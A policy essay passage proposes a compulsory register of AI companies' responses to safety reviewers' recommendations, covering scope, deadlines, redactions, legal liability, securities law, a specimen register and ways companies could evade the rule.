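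The Federal Reserve studies probably understate how much safety staff at AI companies would hold back. An AI company can dismiss an evaluator or stop inviting her to meetings, whereas the Fed chairman can't dismiss other members of the committee. She can also stay silent without anyone noticing, while every committee member is expected to speak. Finally, the committee's words weren't published for five years, and a useful register of AI safety advice would have to appear much sooner.

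On the other hand, the benefit that Hansen and colleagues found may carry over quite well. Newer members brought more data when they had time to prepare, but became quieter when they had to react to the chairman. A written recommendation is much more like the prepared part of the meeting. AI evaluation is also a young field, so most evaluators still have reputations to make and would have a strong reason to check their written advice carefully if the public could read it. They might stop arguing with the chief executive, though, if transcripts of those arguments were also published.

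Outside reviewers face a different pressure, because a company can refuse to work with them again. METR has admitted that this pressure affected what it left out of its public assessment of four companies. It could still include the omitted claims in its private reports to those companies, so the public may have lost more information than the companies did.

A journal referee who annoys one author can review for hundreds of others, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models. An evaluator could lose much of its work if one of those companies cut off access, and under the terms METR accepted in that assessment, a company could leave without telling anyone. An evaluator also can't withhold its name, as 92% of Elsevier's referees did, because readers need to know who examined the model.

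Still, an evaluator's reputation, unlike most employees' careers, depends on readers believing that it would criticise a company when necessary. In November 2026, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold, even though METR presumably hoped to be invited back. Publication gives evaluators a reason to speak as well as a reason to be careful. They would be more inclined to speak if a company couldn't quietly end the relationship after a bad review.

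## What a disclosure rule for AI developers would have to specify

An evaluator who fears publicity can advise the executive orally without writing anything down. A disclosure rule must therefore specify which advice it covers and how it must be recorded, or the rule's other provisions would have nothing to apply to.

### Which recommendations count

The widest rule would cover any proposal from any employee. It would include warnings that never go through formal review, such as those from the OpenAI staff who wanted to alert the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker. But people at a large developer make suggestions all day in chat channels and code reviews. Nobody could read a register of them all, and employees would become guarded where they now talk most freely.

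A rule that covered only formal reviews would be much easier to run, because each review has a date, a scope and a final document. Its weakness is that the company decides what to review. In August 2026, members of Congress led by Rep. Greg Casar demanded information from Anthropic about security incidents involving its models. A follow-up letter from Casar's office lists the questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the risk. A company that registered only formal reviews could answer that question by showing a register with no warnings in it, even if an engineer had emailed her manager about the danger a month earlier.

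Lawmakers could also limit the register to advice about serious harm. This would keep the register short, but whoever rated the severity of the advice would decide what the register included. The reviewer should make that rating, and the executive should be able to dispute it in the response but not change it. A reviewer who rated everything severe would soon lose credibility, because readers could compare the entries.

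The most workable rule would probably cover written proposals above the threshold from commissioned reviewers and from employees whose jobs include safety, and give anyone else a short form for submitting one. The rule still wouldn't cover an impression like that of OpenAI's GPT-4o testers, who aren't known to have proposed anything. A sign-off question would help, with the company asking every tester and safety lead in writing before each release whether they would take any further step first. An answer such as "I would wait a week and find out why it feels odd" would count as a recommendation.

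### Who keeps the register

The company can easily keep a register of recommendations because it has the documents and knows what it did about each one. But it can also reword a recommendation, mark partly finished work "complete" as the British government did after Grenfell, or take the register offline.

A reviewer would describe her own advice more faithfully than the company would, but she may not know what the company did after she left. If she is an employee, she would also have to evaluate her own boss in public.

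Shared control avoids most of these problems. The reviewer writes the recommendation, the company writes the response, and neither can edit the other's text. An outside reviewer grades the response to her own advice, while someone outside the chain of command, such as an embedded assessor, grades the responses to employees' recommendations. A regulator could host the page and record the date of every change. Sometimes the two sides will contradict each other, as OpenAI and METR did over whether OpenAI had set clear criteria for gpt-oss, and readers benefit from seeing both accounts in one place.

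### When silence becomes a refusal

If only an explicit "no" counted as a rejection, executives would avoid disclosure by never giving one. A fixed deadline is better but can fall too late. In the filter case, the evaluator asks for a delay three weeks before the release. With a 30-day deadline, the company could release the model on day 21 while her advice was still "under consideration", and the refusal would be disclosed on day 30, nine days too late to affect the release.

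The rule should treat advice as rejected at the deadline or when the company takes the step the advice was meant to prevent, whichever comes first. Releasing a model would then count as rejecting advice to delay it. This could occasionally be unfair to an executive who received a long recommendation the night before a launch, but he could give the short notice as his reason for rejecting it.

Companies need to be able to defer a decision on a recommendation, since relevant evidence may still be coming, but they should be able to do so only once. The deferral should have an end date and describe what the company will do in the meantime. An acceptance should name an action and a date, so accepting "in principle" wouldn't count. The register should also split each recommendation into parts that the company can accept separately. For example, advice to retrain a filter and delay a release would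 have two entries.

### When the public sees an entry

Publishing a rejected recommendation before a release lets outsiders object while the company can still change its decision, but it also reveals launch plans to competitors and may point attackers to weaknesses. Publishing a year later avoids both problems, but by then the company may have replaced the model. Publishing only what a company fails to fix, as the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does after 12 months, encourages fixes but doesn't suit a recommendation to delay a release, which can't be followed once the model is out.

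Different readers could see the entry at different times. The board and the regulator, who can act on it, would receive the full entry within two working days of a refusal and before the release. The public would see it on release day, alongside the system card. A recommendation to fix a problem could stay off the public page for perhaps 60 days, or permanently if the reviewer agreed that the company had fixed it. The register should at least include a count of these cases, so that readers know how often the company needed correcting.

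The rule would need another trigger for models that are never released to the public, such as 90 days after the decision. This would sometimes reveal that an unreleased model exists. Companies can evidently tolerate that, since Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in its August 2026 risk report without any plan to release it.

### Names and missing entries

The register should identify employees by team and outside evaluators by organisation, because reviewers seem to mind being named more than having their recommendations published. It should give the title of the executive who rejected the recommendation, since he is the one exercising power. Readers could not judge an employee's expertise or ask her questions, but a regulator could still do both in private.

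Readers can't see that an entry is missing, so someone has to check for omissions. The company's internal auditors know where to look but work for the company. An outside audit firm is more independent, though it may want to keep the company as a client. A regulator has the least reason to be lenient but probably the fewest staff available. Reviewers can also check with little effort, because each knows what she proposed. If the company had to give each reviewer a receipt with her entry's number, it could omit the entry only if she kept quiet.

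An auditor could also use a method that biologists use to count fish to estimate how many entries are missing. Suppose the register has 40 entries. Without consulting it, the auditor interviews staff, searches their messages and finds 20 recommendations that belong there. If 16 of those 20 are in the register, it contains about 80% of all the recommendations it should. The true total is then about 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50, so roughly ten are missing. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and it will be too low if the company omits the same recommendations that staff are afraid to mention. Even so, the four omissions the auditor found would be a reason to keep looking.

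### Entries that would help an attacker or a competitor

Some entries, like the filter finding, would have to stay secret until the company had fixed the problem. Others might reveal how a company trains its models. But if the company alone decides what to withhold, it can also withhold entries just because they are embarrassing.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy partly addresses the problem of redactions. It lists four grounds for redacting a risk report (legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy) and allows others. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. In a full external review, the reviewers comment publicly on the redactions without revealing the hidden text. They describe the redactions in general terms and say whether they accept Anthropic's reasons, whether it has fairly balanced its own interests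 against the public's, and whether any redacted passage is material to their disagreements with the report.

A judgement on whether the hidden text bears on the dispute would be especially useful in a register. Readers would then know whether they can evaluate the company's reason without that text, or need to wait for it or ask a regulator to look.

METR, an outside reviewer, has assessed the redactions in two Anthropic reports. METR (2025) found those in the pilot sabotage report justified on balance. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined five redactions in the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had made four of them to protect intellectual property. METR found no intellectual property in one of those four, though it agreed that the passage was commercially sensitive. It thought that publishing any of the five passages would have hurt Anthropic without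 telling the public much about the risk, but that Anthropic could have released part of one with little harm to itself.

Under this procedure, a reviewer who thinks a redaction is unjustified can say so, but can't publish the passage or make Anthropic publish it. Reviewers also assess only the text that Anthropic redacted. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out other information that it had shared with METR privately. For example, Anthropic told METR that an automated check for bad incentives in the model's training tasks had failed to run on 4% of them, and that staff had then done a basic check of those tasks by hand. METR published this, but it didn't have to. If a risk report never mentions a rejected recommendation, reviewers have no redaction to comment on.

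The policy also requires full external reviews only in narrow circumstances. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic redacted one incident completely. It had asked an instance of its Mythos 5 model to compare the draft with internal records. The Next Web reports that the model ranked the incident among the most informative about alignment and wrote that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair, but kept the redaction. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it, but a company's own model is a poor substitute for an outside reviewer.

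Companies should never be able to redact a register entry's number, date, severity, outcome or reason for secrecy. For trade secrets, the rule could borrow the standard in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, which withheld commercial information only if no "commensurate public benefit" justified revealing it. Every redaction should have an expiry date. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An AI company may need longer if it can't fix the weakness, but it should have to ask the regulator for an extension.

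### Entries as evidence in lawsuits

Suppose someone uses the weakness in the filter to carry out an attack, and the victims sue the company for negligence. They would want to show that the company knew about the weakness and refused to fix it.

American courts generally admit such evidence. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can use an employee's statement about her own work against her employer, so the evaluator's memo wouldn't count as hearsay. A judge might not accept an outside reviewer's report as proof that the filter was faulty, but could admit it to show that someone had warned the company. Rule 407 stops plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident to prove fault, so that companies won't hesitate to make repairs. It doesn't protect a company that considered a repair before the accident and decided against it.

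This kind of evidence hurt Ford badly in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a case about a Pinto that caught fire after another car hit it from behind. The driver died and a 13-year-old passenger suffered severe burns. The plaintiffs showed that Ford's managers knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was vulnerable and had put off inexpensive fixes. The jury awarded the plaintiffs compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and a California appeals court upheld the reduced award.

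Knowing about a risk doesn't automatically make a company negligent. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is at fault for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the harm. By that test, refusing the $10 million delay looks negligent in the earlier example, where the accident would do $2 billion of harm, but would look reasonable if the harm were only $600 million. A written response with honest figures could therefore help the company's defence.

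Lawyers have good reason to fear that juries would punish a developer for its published reasons for rejecting a safety recommendation. W. Kip Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000) describes experiments in which mock jurors tended to punish companies for having weighed costs against lives at all. A company's lawyers may therefore tell executives to write as little as possible, which would produce vague reasons like those British boards give.

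Publication would matter more before a lawsuit than during one, because victims who knew about a refusal could decide whether to sue, whereas plaintiffs already in court can demand internal documents. Campaigners already use what companies publish. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco, asking for a court order rather than damages. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems. It quotes their chief executives on the danger, along with Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These general warnings are much weaker evidence than a dated refusal to fix a particular filter.

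Congress could create a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from some legal consequences if they meet certain conditions. There is a precedent in transport, where the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports are public but the law bars their use as evidence in suits for damages. Courts can still admit the investigators' separate factual reports.

A safe harbour might change the company's choice in the earlier model. Publishing the refusal cost the company $7 million, of which $6 million came from the refusal's value as proof after an accident. If the safe harbour removed that $6 million, refusing would cost $5 million in total ($4 million plus the remaining $1 million from publication), compared with $6 million for avoiding the advice and $10 million for accepting it. The company would therefore refuse openly instead of arranging not to hear the advice. The public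 would get a more honest record, but fear of a lawsuit would no longer push the company towards the delay.

A narrow safe harbour seems a reasonable compromise. It would keep the register entry out of damages suits but leave the original memo and test results available to plaintiffs, so the company would be about as exposed in court as it is now. It shouldn't apply to false, late or incomplete entries, or to a company that relies on the entry in its own defence. Regulators should be free to use any entry.

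### What listed companies tell investors

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 in the largest stock offering ever, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). It now owes investors the same duties as Meta and Alphabet do, and investors who lose money may argue that it should have told them about advice it rejected.

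The drafters of a disclosure rule would first have to deal with the Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). A subsidiary of Macquarie Infrastructure stored liquids including a fuel oil with about 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for shipping fuel, effective by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its shares fell 41%. Moab, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), which bars false and misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities.

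The Supreme Court unanimously held that the rule doesn't cover "pure omissions", where a company says nothing on a subject, even if another regulation required it to speak. The rule does cover half-truths, which the Court described as statements that tell the truth "only so far as it goes" and leave out critical qualifying information. The Securities and Exchange Commission can still punish a company for omitting information the agency's regulations require. Moab's case then returned to the Second Circuit with claims that Macquarie had told half-truths, according to that court's opinion in *City of Riviera Beach Gen. Emps. Ret. Sys. v. MacQuarie*.

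An AI company that never mentions its reviewers is therefore fairly safe from a private suit under this rule. A company that says it acted on its reviewers' advice, after adopting ten minor suggestions and rejecting the only serious one, might have told a half-truth. So might a company whose voluntary register leaves out the worst entries without saying so. The law thus gives a cautious company a reason to publish nothing, which is an argument for making the register compulsory. A compulsory register should include a signed statement that it is complete, because hiding an entry would then make the company's statement false rather than just being an omission.

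The law is stricter about the registration statement a company files before it sells shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can sue if the company left out a material fact it had to include. No regulation specifically requires the company to include rejected safety advice. But in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court said a company can mislead investors by stating an opinion without disclosing serious advice against it. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful after its lawyers advised otherwise. The Court added that a company needn't disclose every doubt, such as a junior lawyer's when all the senior lawyers disagreed. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could mislead investors by saying it believed its safeguards were adequate after its whole biology team had advised the opposite.

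Anthropic warned in its S-1 filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Investors can't tell from a warning this broad whether the company follows its reviewers' advice. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that the company had played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A register would give investors some evidence of that willingness.

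Investors can sue only over material facts, which are those a reasonable investor would consider important. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, so a refusal to spend $10 million on a delay would rarely be material on cost alone. It might be material if the danger could shut down a major product. Securities law can therefore support a disclosure rule but can't replace it, because it protects shareholders from losses rather than the public from attacks.

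### A specimen register

The following register is for an invented model released on 1 June. The reviewers labelled all four recommendations severe.

| Entry | Recommendation | Company's response | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside evaluator: allow 100 attempts per task instead of 10 in all 12 hacking tests | Rejected. We tried this on the three tests where the model did best, and its top score rose from 31% to 34%. Our danger threshold is 60%. We will rerun all 12 tests if any score passes 45%. | Evaluator: adequate reason |
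| 2 | Safety team: stop letting the model edit our source code until monitoring covers every session, up from 70% now | Rejected. Existing safeguards are appropriate, and several teams rely on the model. | Embedded assessor: no answer about the other 30% of sessions |
| 3 | Outside evaluator: test the suicide safeguards in ten more languages before release | Deferred to 15 July. We will block those languages until then. | Evaluator: acceptable while the block works |
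| 4 | Safety team: delay release until we repair [withheld: weakness in a misuse safeguard] | Rejected. [Withheld] catches most cases. Full text due by 30 August. | Auditor: redaction justified, but the withheld text is central to the dispute |

The first rejection is sound because the company tried the idea where it was most likely to matter, reported the result and specified a figure that would change its decision. In the second, the company never addresses unmonitored sessions.

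A board member would receive the full text before 1 June. She could ask how long it would take to monitor the remaining 30% of sessions and, if the answer was two weeks, press the board to suspend the model's access to the source code until that monitoring was in place. For entry 4, she could find in the full text how many cases "most" means. Without the register, she might not have known that the safety team had objected to either decision.

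A regulator could compare this company with others. If two competitors already monitored every session, it would be harder to believe that monitoring 70% was appropriate. The regulator could also request the raw scores behind entry 1 and check on 16 July whether the company had run the language tests. If it had the power to block releases, it could block the launch over entry 4.

A journalist would see only the public version. She could ask a security researcher whether the reasoning in entry 1 holds up, and ask the company about the unmonitored sessions. She could report that the company had released the model with a weakness its own staff wanted to repair first. But she couldn't say whether that was reckless, because the safeguard she can't read about might catch 51% of cases or 99%. She would know to ask again on 30 August. If she wrote only that the company had rejected three severe warnings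 out of four, she would wrongly imply that entry 1 was as bad as entry 2.

### Following the wording and defeating the purpose

The executive in the filter case could still keep his refusal off the register. He reads the evaluator's draft, tells her that the launch date is fixed and suggests that she leave out her recommendation to delay. She submits only the advice to retrain the filter, and he accepts it the same day. The register is accurate, but its readers don't learn that she wanted to delay the launch.

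To stop this, the rule should require an entry as soon as a reviewer shares a proposal with anyone who has authority over the release, and the entry should show any later changes. If the executive showed the reviewer monitoring data that resolved her concern, she could withdraw the proposed delay and add a line explaining why. Reviewers would probably share fewer half-formed ideas, which is a real loss. The sign-off question helps if the executive pressures the reviewer before she has written anything. She would have to answer it in writing to the board committee, and few executives would risk asking an employee to mislead the board.

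Companies could try other methods, and each needs its own clause:

| What the company does | Clause that would stop it |
|---|---|
| Calls the advice "feedback" or "considerations" | Any proposal to test, change, delay or stop something counts, whatever its title |
| Accepts everything "in principle" | An acceptance without an action and a date counts as a rejection |
| Limits outside reviews to quick, cheap changes | The company publishes the scope, and severe proposals outside it still count |
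| Sends all advice through its lawyers so that it can claim legal privilege | Reviewers file directly in the register, and the company can withhold only genuine legal advice |
| Buries severe entries among hundreds of trivial ones | The register lists entries by the reviewer's severity label |
| Quietly drops a critical reviewer | The company names the reviewers of each release and explains any departure |

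The clause on scope would be the hardest to enforce. A reviewer with 14 days and no access to the safeguards can't easily form a severe objection to them, even if the rule would let her file one. A company could also commission fewer reviews, or none. The rule would therefore have to specify a minimum set of reviews before each release or major internal deployment, and the access and time reviewers need.
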